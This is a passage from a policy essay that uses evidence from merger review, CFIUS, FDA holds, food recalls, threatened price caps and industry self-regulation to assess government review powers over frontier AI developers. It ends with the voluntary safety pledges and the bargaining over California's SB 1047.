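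None of this reveals how many mergers companies never proposed. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, found a way to estimate that number. From February 2001, an amendment to the act raised the size above which companies had to report a merger from roughly $10–15 million to $50 million. Wollmann compared "newly exempt" mergers, which companies would have had to report before the amendment but not after it, with mergers large enough to be reportable throughout. The paper's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) gives these yearly averages:

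| Average per year | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt mergers: reports to the agencies | 1,732 | 5 |
| Newly exempt mergers: investigations | 160 | 12 |
| Newly exempt mergers: completed | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Still-reportable mergers: reports to the agencies | 1,240 | 950 |
| Still-reportable mergers: investigations | 286 | 250 |
| Still-reportable mergers: completed | 1,536 | 1,271 |
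| Mergers of any size that the agencies blocked | 13 | 9 |

There were fewer newly exempt deals after 2001, but that doesn't by itself show that the amendment discouraged mergers, because the number of larger mergers fell too, and merger activity generally rises and falls with the economy. Wollmann therefore looked at which kinds of companies were merging. Officials mainly worry about horizontal mergers, those between companies in the same industry. If fear of review had been holding companies back, horizontal mergers should have become more common relative to other mergers after 2001, but only among the newly exempt deals.

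Horizontal mergers did increase among newly exempt deals. Leaving out mergers worth more than $150 million, so that the two groups are closer in size, horizontal mergers rose by 0.183 log points relative to other mergers among newly exempt deals and fell by 0.007 among still-reportable deals. The difference is 0.19 log points, or about 21%. Wollmann was concerned that the software industry might be driving the result, but without it the estimate was 0.226 log points, or about 25%. In the full sample, the amendment led to about 324 additional horizontal mergers a year.

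In the years before the amendment, the agencies blocked an average of 13 mergers a year, counting mergers of all sizes. By Wollmann's estimate, the reporting rule had been preventing about 25 times that many small horizontal mergers. Investigations of newly exempt deals fell by about 148 a year, so even if every lost investigation would have stopped a merger, that would explain less than half of the increase of 324. Wollmann concludes that practically all of the increase came from companies attempting mergers they would not have attempted before.

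The estimate falls to 0.14 log points when it measures dollars instead of deals, and with a standard error of 0.09, the true effect could be zero. Wollmann attributes the erratic dollar figures to a few enormous mergers among the still-reportable deals, such as Exxon's purchase of Mobil. The investigation figures are also partly approximate, because the FTC did not publish all of its own and Wollmann had to double the Justice Department's.

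Stapp accepts that the rule change increased merger activity but disputes that it harmed competition. The industry codes in the study are much broader than the markets that antitrust officials examine. In 52 of 80 cartel cases from the 1970s, the affected market made up less than 1% of the industry under its code. Two companies with the same code may therefore not compete at all. Stapp also suggests that companies might have been avoiding the expense of review, or a mistaken challenge to a harmless merger.

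The first objection matters less here, because the question is whether companies respond to a review power, not whether the deals they drop are harmful. The second matters more. Ordinary filing costs cannot explain the result, since they applied to other mergers as well as horizontal ones. However, horizontal mergers are more likely to face a long investigation, which is expensive even if officials approve the deal. The study therefore cannot separate the fear of refusal from the fear of delay. A similar study of AI developers would have the same problem, since a few months' delay might harm them almost as much as a refusal.

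The amendment removed only the duty to notify the agencies of exempt mergers in advance. It did not change which mergers were illegal, and the agencies could still challenge an exempt merger in court. Wollmann's study is therefore evidence that a halt power loses much of its influence when officials don't hear about a case in time. AI developers lost a similar duty in January 2025, when President Trump rescinded the order that had made them report large training runs, but too few companies train such models to repeat Wollmann's comparison.

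Companies also try to avoid the agencies' notice. Wollmann notes in a later paper, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, that many antitrust lawyers warn clients that announcing an exempt merger can alert officials to it. From 2001 to 2011, mergers with undisclosed prices increased by nearly 50% relative to those with published prices. Among the deals with undisclosed prices, horizontal mergers increased relative to others, as they had among newly exempt deals.

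Some companies may adjust deals to stay below the reporting threshold. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found 28–45% more deals just below the threshold than expected. The law forbids companies to manipulate a price to avoid reporting. Wollmann, in his appendix, urges caution about such evidence because buyers like round numbers. In his data, 293 deals were worth exactly $50 million.

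The evidence is mixed on whether the mergers that review discourages are the harmful ones. Feng, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Mergers that Matter*, studied acquisitions of patented drugs between 2007 and 2019. When the buyer owned a competing drug and the deal was too small to report, the net price rose by 60% on average. After larger deals, the rise was small and statistically insignificant. In kidney dialysis, according to Wollmann's *How to Get Away With Merger*, there are many acquisitions that the agencies would block more than 95% of the time if they knew in advance, but less than 5% of the time when the deals are exempt from reporting. A summary in Microeconomic Insights estimates that reporting every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have cost $10 million and brought about $2 billion in benefits. Among hospitals, however, there is no evidence that average price rises differ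 between reported and unreported mergers.

*The Deterrence Effects of U.S. Merger Policy Instruments* (Clougherty and Seldeslachts, 2013) examines which actions by the agencies discourage later mergers. It compares how often the agencies investigated, challenged or prohibited mergers in each industry between 1986 and 1999 with the horizontal mergers that companies in that industry later reported. A higher rate of challenges, which include settlements as well as attempts to block a deal, was followed by fewer horizontal mergers. Investigations had only a slight effect, and prohibitions had no significant effect of their own. Industries differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a sudden change in the law would provide. Still, it suggests that companies pay attention to the conditions officials impose on others, even if officials seldom prohibit a deal.

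### Foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. The Treasury chairs it, and its members include the Defense, Justice and Commerce Departments. The committee can approve a deal, negotiate conditions, usually through a mitigation agreement, or refer the deal to the president, who can prohibit it or order the buyer to sell.

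Most filings are voluntary, but HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out that the committee's power to call in a deal never expires. A buyer that does not file may have to sell the business years later. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* notes that both deals the president prohibited after reviews begun in 2025 had already closed. A buyer that files and wins approval gets a "safe harbour", which means that neither the committee nor the president will reopen the case unless, for instance, the parties gave false information or seriously violated a mitigation agreement.

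According to CFIUS, companies submitted 2,263 full notices of deals between 2016 and 2025, and presidents issued nine decisions, about one for every 250 notices. Over the same period, companies withdrew 555 notices, almost a quarter of the total. Some deals appear more than once in these figures because a company can withdraw a notice and file it again.

Among the 207 notices filed in 2025, the outcomes were as follows:

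| Outcome | Notices |
|---|---|
| Approved after a mitigation agreement or order | 15 |
| Withdrawn, then filed again | 51 |
| Abandoned after the committee found no adequate conditions or the parties rejected its terms | 7 |
| Abandoned for commercial reasons | 3 |
| Prohibited by the president | 2 |

Security concerns therefore changed or ended at least 24 deals, only two of which required a presidential order. The committee also set conditions in some other cases, mostly to limit risks while it reviewed a deal or while the parties abandoned it. In all, 12% of notices led to mitigation measures or conditions.

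The withdrawals show the bargaining more clearly than the merger statistics do, because the committee explains them. In most cases, it had told the companies that their deal posed a security risk, and they withdrew to get more time to consider its terms. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that companies withdrew and refiled 18% of notices in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 25% in 2025. These withdrawals are a less demanding test of the theory than changes made before anyone objects, because the companies had already heard objections, although the prohibition they were trying to avoid was still only a possibility.

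Many of the terms companies agree to would be familiar to an AI developer. Mitigation agreements can require a company to keep unauthorised people away from its technology, separate its computer networks, appoint a security officer approved by the government or pay for independent audits. The committee was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions at the end of 2025, and its members made 40 site visits that year. It does not publish a compliance rate, and it acknowledges that many violations do not lead to a penalty. The figures are therefore good evidence that companies make commitments under the threat of prohibition, but much weaker evidence that they keep them.

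The figures also leave out investors who gave up before filing, perhaps because they expected the committee to object, and some deals that investors completed without telling the committee. In 2025 the committee identified thousands of possible unreported deals, looked closely at 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. In two other cases, the companies filed after officials contacted them but before a formal request.

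Congress also expanded the committee's jurisdiction in a 2018 law, extending it to some minority investments. The main rules took effect in February 2020. Investors submitted 94 declarations, a shorter type of filing, in 2019 and 164 in 2021. But these figures cover deals that investors brought to the committee. A test of deterrence like Wollmann's would need data on the deals they dropped or redesigned, and would have to account for the pandemic, which disrupted investment in the same years.

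### Drug trials

A company or university that wants to test an unapproved drug on people in the United States generally has to file an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trial may begin 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order to delay or suspend a trial. A full hold stops all the work under the application, and a partial hold stops some of it, such as one dose or one age group. The FDA can impose a hold if, for example, participants would face an unreasonable risk or the application contains too little information to judge the risk. The FDA then has to explain the problem, and the trial can start or resume once the FDA is satisfied that the applicant has fixed it.

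Lapteva and Pariser (2016), in *Investigational New Drug Applications*, examined a year of new applications and found that the FDA had put about 9% of them on hold. Presidents prohibit a much smaller share of foreign investments, but the two rates measure different things because a hold is often an instruction to fix something. The 9% also covers only holds on first applications, though the FDA can stop a trial at any time.

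*Intrathecal Onasemnogene Abeparvovec for Sitting, Nonambulatory Patients with Spinal Muscular Atrophy* describes a trial of increasing doses of a gene therapy. The sponsor had enrolled four of a planned 24 patients in the high-dose group when the FDA imposed a partial hold because of nerve damage in an animal study. The hold led the sponsor to carry out longer animal safety studies. The sponsor sent the FDA the results, and the FDA lifted the hold in July 2021.

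A hold can also end a trial. *Palovarotene for patients with multiple hereditary exostosis* reports on a trial of a drug for a disease that causes bony growths. In December 2019 the FDA imposed a partial hold for patients under 14, because studies of the same drug in another disease had raised concerns that children's bones would stop growing too early. All recruitment and dosing stopped, and the trial ended less than four months later.

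Consulting the regulator does not always help. *17-Hydroxyprogesterone caproate to prolong pregnancy after preterm rupture of the membranes* describes a trial whose drug supplier received an FDA warning about its factory in December 2010. The supplier told the researchers that it had prepared their drug in a separate facility, and independent tests had found no problem with it. The trial's safety board still recommended asking the FDA whether the warning affected the trial. The FDA asked for the test records and then, on 24 January 2011, imposed a full hold, and the trial ended early. The FDA might have acted on its own warning anyway, but asking risked prompting the hold, and an AI developer that volunteers a model for testing takes a similar risk.

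These cases and the 9% rate are evidence that the threat of a hold is credible, but they do not show how much testing drug companies would do without that threat. Companies have other reasons to test, including the risk of lawsuits and the need to convince doctors. Most of the sponsors whose trials went ahead had presumably planned them with the FDA's rules in mind, but the hold rate does not show how many would have taken the same precautions without those rules.

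In 1962, Congress expanded the FDA's review of new drugs, which had covered only safety, by requiring companies to prove that the drugs work. A simple comparison of drug testing before and after that year would not isolate the law's effect. The thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, helped to bring about the law, but it also gave companies and doctors their own reasons to demand better evidence.

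### Food recalls

Until 2011, the FDA could not order a recall of most foods. It could warn the public, go to court to seize the food, or ask the company to recall it. The Food Safety Modernization Act then gave the FDA the power to order a recall if there is a reasonable probability that a food is contaminated or contains an undeclared allergen and will cause serious illness or death. The FDA must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily.

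This offer makes voluntary action and the threat of an order part of the same procedure. In 2013 the FDA sent such notices to the pet treat maker Kasel Associated Industries and the dietary supplement maker USPlabs. Both companies then recalled products. The FDA issued its first mandatory order in April 2018, seven years after it gained the power, when Triangle Pharmanaturals refused to recall salmonella-contaminated kratom, a herbal product. Almost all other food recalls have been formally voluntary.

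Almost all food recalls were also voluntary before 2011, when the FDA had no power to order them, so the new power may not explain that record. Companies already had good reasons to act, since people who fall ill can sue and supermarkets can stop buying. The two cases from 2013 are better evidence because the recalls followed formal notices under the new law, though the companies might have recalled the food after a public warning alone. A better test would be whether recalls of contaminated food sped up after 2011 more than recalls of products for which the FDA's powers had not changed.

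### How AI review differs

The older regimes have relatively settled tests. The test in American merger law is whether a deal may substantially reduce competition, and decades of court decisions help lawyers predict the answer. FDA regulations list the grounds for a clinical hold. A company can often change its plan to make a refusal less likely. An AI developer facing a classified threshold, or a letter like the one Anthropic received, may want to satisfy officials without knowing how. CFIUS review is closer to the AI case, because national security is a broad test and the committee's reasoning is mostly confidential. But its safe harbour gives companies a clear reward for cooperating, while a developer that volunteers a model under Executive Order 14409 gets no similar protection.

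Deadlines also limit how much a reviewer can gain by delay. Merging companies and drug sponsors may usually go ahead if the agency does nothing within 30 days. CFIUS has 45 days for a review and normally another 45 for an investigation, after which the president has 15 days to decide. But companies that withdraw and refile a CFIUS notice restart the clock, and interruptions in government funding paused the committee's deadlines for more than 120 days in total during its 2025 cases. Under an export licence requirement, by contrast, the developer has to keep waiting if officials do nothing.

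Companies and their lawyers can also learn from past merger and CFIUS reviews, while AI developers have only the June 2026 halt to learn from. Companies file about 2,000 merger reports and 200 CFIUS notices each year, and many of the same law firms handle case after case. Those firms can tell clients which deals tend to run into problems and what conditions reviewers usually accept.

Finally, a merging company can make the government prove its case to a judge, as GTCR did. Because the agencies could lose, they have a reason to choose cases carefully and settle for reasonable conditions. Drug sponsors can appeal within the FDA. The courts have less control over national security decisions. Congress largely shielded the president's CFIUS decisions from judicial review, and it exempted most of the Commerce Department's work under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual procedure for challenging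 agencies. A developer could still bring a constitutional claim or argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority, but it might have to keep its model off the market during the case. If it needs to restore access quickly, it has more reason to agree to whatever officials ask, even if that has little to do with the model's safety.

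## Evidence from threatened rules and supervised self-regulation

The agencies that review mergers, investments and drugs already have their powers, but companies may also change their conduct because of a law that politicians have only proposed, or because their own industry polices them. In the early 1990s, politicians threatened drug companies and credit card issuers with price controls that never became law, and economists later measured how the companies responded. The nuclear and chemical industries each set up a programme to police their own members, but only the nuclear programme worked closely with a regulator that could shut a member's plant. These cases help separate whether a threat leads companies to make a promise from whether they keep it.

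### Drug prices during the Clinton health reform

In 1990, as drug prices were becoming a political issue, the drugmaker Merck promised not to raise its prices faster than inflation. No other major company followed. The pressure grew in January 1993, when President Clinton put Hillary Clinton in charge of a task force on health care reform. That spring, leaks suggested that the task force would recommend price controls. By one measure, drug company shares fell by more than 40% relative to the market over the year it spent drawing up its plan. Nine companies, including Merck, had made the inflation pledge by 12 March, and twelve more joined during 1993.

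Ellison and Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, examined what happened to the prices themselves, using monthly list prices for 106 of the best-selling prescription drugs between 1989 and 1996. For antibiotics, they also had the prices that hospitals, drugstores and other buyers paid, which are usually lower than list prices because buyers negotiate discounts.

In the six months to October 1993, companies changed 162 of the list prices in the data, and 82 of those changes were increases of almost exactly 4.2%. No more than one or two prices had risen by that amount in any earlier period. The figure probably came from a March speech by the president of the industry's trade association, who mentioned that producer prices for drugs had risen by 4.2% in 1992. Using 4.2% was a slightly generous reading of the pledge, because most of the association's documents gave the limit as consumer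 price inflation, which had not been above 4% since July 1991.

Drug price increases were slowing anyway in the early 1990s, perhaps because of changes in demand. To find out whether politics played a part, Ellison and Wolfram compared companies that were more and less exposed to regulation. Companies that sold mainly to older patients were more exposed, because Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, offered the government a convenient way to control prices. These companies were more likely than others to choose a 4.2% price increase in 1993, but had been less likely to choose an increase of about that size a year earlier.

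The evidence for this comparison is fairly weak. The 1993 result is significant only at the 10% level, and a second measure of exposure, the time left on a company's patents, did not predict which companies chose 4.2%. In an earlier version of the research, *Pharmaceutical Prices and Political Activity*, Ellison and Wolfram found that companies with longer patents and growing political donations slowed their price increases more than competitors did in 1992 and 1994. Exposed companies behaved differently in both versions, but the kind of exposure that mattered was not the same.

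It is also unclear how much the companies gave up. A company that had planned an increase of 7% gave something up by settling for 4.2%, but one that had planned 3% could have used the common figure to justify charging more. Ellison and Wolfram assume in their statistical model that companies used 4.2% as a ceiling. They also cite Knittel and Stango's research on credit cards, which found that official price ceilings helped companies collude.

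The prices buyers paid for antibiotics in 1993 showed some signs of coordination, but these were less striking than the signs in list prices. Ellison and Wolfram suggest that the companies may have cared mostly about list prices because those were public. Alternatively, the companies may have tried to hold down all their prices and failed because they sold so many products to so many buyers. Ellison and Wolfram also describe Erfle and McMillan's earlier study of the oil price shock of the late 1970s. When evening television covered the shock heavily, large American oil companies were more likely to cut the price of home heating oil relative to the price of oil for power companies, a price few voters would have noticed.

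On 12 March 1993, the drug industry's trade association asked the Justice Department for an exemption from antitrust law so that it could run a voluntary programme to hold price increases to inflation. The department asked why the industry needed an agreement if companies had already made separate pledges. The association replied that an agreement would allow independent audits and a policy on companies that broke the limit. The department refused the request on 1 October.

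The Clinton plan, published that September, left out general price controls on drugs, and Congress shelved it a year later. Companies' restraint may have contributed to this, but the reform failed for many reasons, and Ellison and Wolfram do not claim the pledges defeated it. They found little evidence that the most affected companies later raised prices faster to make up for what they had lost.

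### Credit card rates under a threatened cap

On 11 November 1991, President George H. W. Bush said at a dinner that he would like credit card rates to come down. Almost immediately, the Senate voted 74 to 19 to cap them at 14%, when the largest card issuers were charging 19.8%. By 19 November, the banks had lobbied hard against the cap, the White House had retracted Bush's comments, and the House of Representatives looked unlikely to pass it. Many members of Congress still wanted to revisit the cap in 12 or 18 months and decide based on what issuers had done with their rates. By late April 1992, the press reported that the threat of a cap had eased.

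*Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market* (Stango, 2002) relies on the same idea as the contingency premise, that a threatened cap gives companies a reason to cut prices only if lower prices make the cap less likely. The episode is a good test because the proposals in Congress made that connection explicit, which is unusual.

Average credit card rates had barely moved for years, but they fell by about half a percentage point within a year of the threat and by about two points within three years. These estimates vary a little depending on how Stango adjusted for changes in general interest rates. He then compared nearly 200 issuers. Politicians had aimed their criticism at the largest issuers, so those issuers had the most influence over whether Congress acted. In 1992 the 20 largest cut their rates by 0.5 to 1.3 points more than the others, and three of his four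 estimates of this difference were statistically significant.

Other pressures besides the threat were pushing rates down. AT&T and other large companies from outside banking had entered the market and were competing aggressively, especially with the biggest issuers. Issuers were also getting better at judging which customers would repay, which let them offer low introductory rates to the customers they wanted. Stango accepts that these changes could explain much of the fall in rates, particularly after the threat had eased.

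He therefore looked at share prices, which became the focus of the journal version (Stango, 2003). Over eleven trading days from 12 November 1991, shares in the large card issuers fell by 10.6%, while the whole market fell by 3.9%. Credit card lending made up only about a tenth of most of these companies' assets, so investors seem to have taken the threat seriously.

Stango also found 18 announcements of rate cuts by large issuers between 1986 and 1996, 11 of them within a year of Bush's remark. In normal times, a rate cut had no clear effect on the announcing company's share price, and its rivals' shares tended to slip. While the threat lasted, the announcing company's shares rose by over 10% more than market movements would predict, and its rivals' shares rose by about 4–6%. A lower chance of a cap explains why investors would value a bank more highly because another bank had cut its prices,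 which ordinary competition does not easily explain. The test is limited by its size. Only three announcements count as made under threat, because two others came too soon after Bush's remark for Stango to separate their effects from those of the remark.

The rivals' gains also show why an industry may do less than it should to avoid a law. If an issuer's shares rise when a competitor cuts its rates, the issuer has some reason to wait for that cut. But the companies that announced cuts gained more than their rivals, so waiting was not obviously the better choice.

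Credit card rates stayed low after the threat had eased. Stango thinks the threat never fully disappeared, citing a later rumour that President Clinton was considering a cap. Shares in three companies that specialised in credit cards fell by an average of 11% in a day, then recovered when the White House denied the rumour. But the new competition would also have kept rates down. The drug companies' prices likewise did not catch up after 1994, but companies may leave a price alone for reasons unrelated to a past threat.

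Both studies support the idea that a law can influence companies before it exists. They are less informative about safety, because politicians could look up a credit card rate or a list price to see whether it had changed. When a company promises to manage a dangerous process more carefully, outsiders have to rely on inspections or the company's word.

### Self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals

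In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect each nuclear plant and reports their findings to the utility's chief executive. The teams include staff from other utilities. Joseph Rees called his study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against the whole industry.

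The utilities also answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants and can order them to close. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. A manager who ignored INPO's advice therefore risked a federal inspection and possible closure, as well as embarrassment in front of other utilities. In terms of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, INPO provided the milder measures and the NRC the most severe one.

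Pressure from other utilities was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board another harsh report, and the company's top executives left the following year.

The chemical industry also acted after a disaster, the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. King and Lenox cite industry polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a company could do little to improve its reputation alone. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, launched a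 programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but not results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The programme did not require anyone from outside to check it. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had not expelled any for this reason. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law often restricts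 the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on each other.

King and Lenox found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than chemical companies outside the programme. They had considered two risks of a programme without penalties. Companies with poor records might join to look like the good ones, or members might adopt the codes on paper without making the effort to carry them out. Either would create what they call a "smoke screen", since outsiders would see the same promises from careful and careless companies.

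The result does not prove that joining made companies worse. Companies chose whether to join, and those that did may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected how quickly they improved. The industry as a whole was getting cleaner, and in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. The industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, so it at least accepted that outside checks are worth having.

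INPO worked with the NRC behind it, while Responsible Care failed even though chemical companies also faced environmental inspectors and fines. The difference is that those inspectors enforced the law, not the association's codes, so a company could comply with its permits and neglect the codes without official penalty.

The utilities ran a small number of similar plants and mostly did not compete for customers, which made it easier to share information about mistakes, while chemical companies made thousands of different products and often competed. The evidence also differs. Every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, and the NRC was tightening its own rules after Three Mile Island. The case for INPO therefore depends on detailed accounts of how managers behaved, whereas King and Lenox had a comparison group. Frontier AI developers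 resemble the utilities because there are few of them and they have reason to fear one another's accidents, but they compete at least as hard as chemical companies do.

Selection may also make industry codes look worse than they are. Nash, who has compared such codes, notes that trade associations impose them in industries that the public and the government see as unsafe or untrustworthy. A disappointing record may therefore partly reflect how hard those industries are to manage.

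### Making a promise and keeping it

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, directly tested when companies' commitments to self-regulate led to better compliance and when they remained gestures. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution.

Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through, so self-regulation was least reliable at the facilities that most needed to improve.

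The finding about explicit threats counts against the idea that a bigger threat produces a better commitment. In the voluntary-agreement model, firms always provide the protection they promise, so this problem does not arise. Suppose instead that a threatened firm promises a protection level of 5 and delivers half of it, while an unthreatened firm promises 3 and delivers all of it. The threatened firm provides less protection, 2.5 instead of 3, despite promising more.

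Short and Toffel explain their results partly by managers' motives. Managers who commit to something because they think it is right have a reason to carry it out even when nobody is pressing them. An explicit threat may weaken that reason, so that managers come to see the commitment as something they must do to be left alone, and do as little of it as they can. The taxpayer in Ayres and Braithwaite's example reacted similarly to an accusation of fraud.

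Self-interest could produce the same pattern even if motives never changed. A threat gives a firm a reason to sign, but once the pressure eases, the firm compares the cost of keeping its promise with the expected cost of breaking it. If keeping the promise costs $30 million and being caught breaking it costs $100 million, a firm that cares only about money keeps the promise when the chance of being caught is above 30%. If the penalty rises to $300 million, a chance above 10% is enough. But if nobody inspects the firm, no penalty is large enough to make it keep the promise, however strong the original threat was.

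Defenders of threats can reasonably reply that a threat changes who makes promises. In a hypothetical group of 100 facilities, 20 promise to improve without a threat, and 16 of them do. The regulator then threatens all 100, and another 40 make the promise, of which 14 keep it. The share of promises kept falls from 80% to 50%, but 30 facilities improve instead of 16, even though the original 20 behave as before. If the threat offended some of the original 20, so that only 10 of them kept their promises, the total would still be 24. The threat would do harm only if it both discouraged willing facilities and persuaded very few reluctant ones. For example, if only 10 of the original 20 and 4 of the 40 newcomers kept their promises, the total would fall to 14.

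Short and Toffel's finding concerns how often facilities follow through, so it does not show which of these cases is closest to the truth. But the defender's arithmetic leaves out the harm done by broken promises. In the first version of the example, the number of facilities that promise and do nothing rises from 4 to 30. If officials or the public cannot tell these facilities from those that keep their promises, they may decide that the problem is under control and stop pressing for a law. A threat can therefore worsen the smoke screen that King and Lenox describe.

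The other half of Short and Toffel's result helps the defender more. Close inspection presumably worries a facility in part because an inspector who finds a violation can act on it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement based on deterrence. Their finding about competitors also fits this view, since a manager may be more willing to spend on compliance if rivals cannot save money by cheating.

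A defender of review powers can therefore stop claiming that threatening a particular firm improves its commitments, and argue instead for frequent inspections backed by sanctions that are rarely used. Oversight of the nuclear industry worked roughly this way, with frequent inspections and rare shutdowns. The federal government's approach to frontier AI is almost the reverse, since it has a severe sanction but tests models only with the developer's consent.

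## AI safety commitments made while laws were only proposed

Between July 2023 and February 2026, leading developers made many promises about frontier AI safety, although Congress passed no law requiring them. If a regulatory threat drove these promises, developers should have strengthened them while a strict law looked likely and weakened them once it did not. Unlike in the Segerson and Miceli example, nobody can put a percentage on that likelihood, but its turning points were clear. Political pressure grew through 2023 and most of 2024. It then eased twice, when California's governor vetoed a safety bill in September 2024 and when President Trump rescinded his predecessor's AI order in January 2025.

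### Pledges to the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous capabilities, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased model weights (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

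The White House said it would remind the companies of their responsibilities and "take decisive action to keep Americans safe". But signing required little of the companies at first. The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company could sign without changing a product it already sold. The September text covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best, probably because several new signatories were unlikely to build anything the July wording covered.

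The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. Executive Order 14110, issued three months after the commitments, required some of the information-sharing they covered. The commitments therefore did not prevent federal action, though they may have influenced what it required. OpenAI (2024) wrote that the federal commitments had "reinforced our existing practices", which suggests that signing changed fairly little at OpenAI. When Trump rescinded the order, the voluntary commitments remained in place.

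At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each would publish a safety framework, if it had not already, and define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable. If safeguards could not keep a model's risk below that level, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies were to publish their thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025. They could take advice from governments on the thresholds, but they made the decision, so each company largely controlled when its promise would apply.

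American legislation cannot explain all of these signatures. The 16 signatories included Zhipu.ai from China, the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Samsung and Naver from South Korea. A summit also gives companies good publicity and a chance to meet ministers. Recruitment also continued after American pressure eased. The UK government added more organisations on 7 February 2025, less than three weeks after the rescission, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

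Fewer companies published a framework than promised one. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 12 companies with frameworks by early 2026. At least four of the original 16 signatories therefore had none. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted theirs before the summit.

### Bargaining over SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have gone much further than either set of pledges. An early version described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual certifications. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later summarised a version that covered models costing at least $100 million in computing power to train. Developers would have needed a governance programme before training and a risk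 assessment, subject to outside audit, before using or releasing the model. Cloud companies would have had to identify their customers and be able to shut down computers training an advanced model.

Anthropic (2024) set out its terms in a letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July. It objected most to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would have let the state sue a developer for large penalties because its safety plan fell short of official standards, even if nobody had been hurt. The remedies included deleting a model's weights. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. Its executives had spent months drafting its own framework, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic also argued that a new agency with no experience of building such models might get the standards wrong or follow a political agenda.

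Anthropic wanted the state to require developers to publish a safety plan but let them decide what it contained. Officials would act before any harm only if a developer had no plan, failed to carry out its plan or lied about it, or if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, courts would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic argued that a court would not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's plans, because the maker could not have prevented them, but that an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help.

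Anthropic promised to support the bill if legislators accepted every amendment and said that it "may or may not" support it if they accepted some. They accepted some, and in a second letter, sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the result as halfway between the original bill and its own version. The table compares these versions with SB 53, the law California passed a year later.

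| Issue | SB 1047 in July 2024 | Anthropic's request | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the safety plan | Had to meet state standards | Up to the company | Flexible, with a duty of reasonable care and non-binding state guidance | Up to the company |
| Enforcement before harm | Lawsuits and large penalties | Only for a missing, ignored or misrepresented plan, or imminent catastrophe | Narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders | Fines for breaking the law's duties, including failure to follow the plan |
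| New regulator | Frontier Model Division | None | None, but an existing agency took over some of the division's powers | None |
| Liability tied to the quality of the plan | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Yes | None | Yes | None |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | Anthropic still considered it too short | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |

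Anthropic now thought that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. It still worried about the rules for auditors and about courts issuing orders before any harm had occurred. By its own account, many of its amendments had succeeded and many others had failed. The episode is good evidence that a developer will negotiate hard over a proposed power, and that the result can be weaker than the original proposal.

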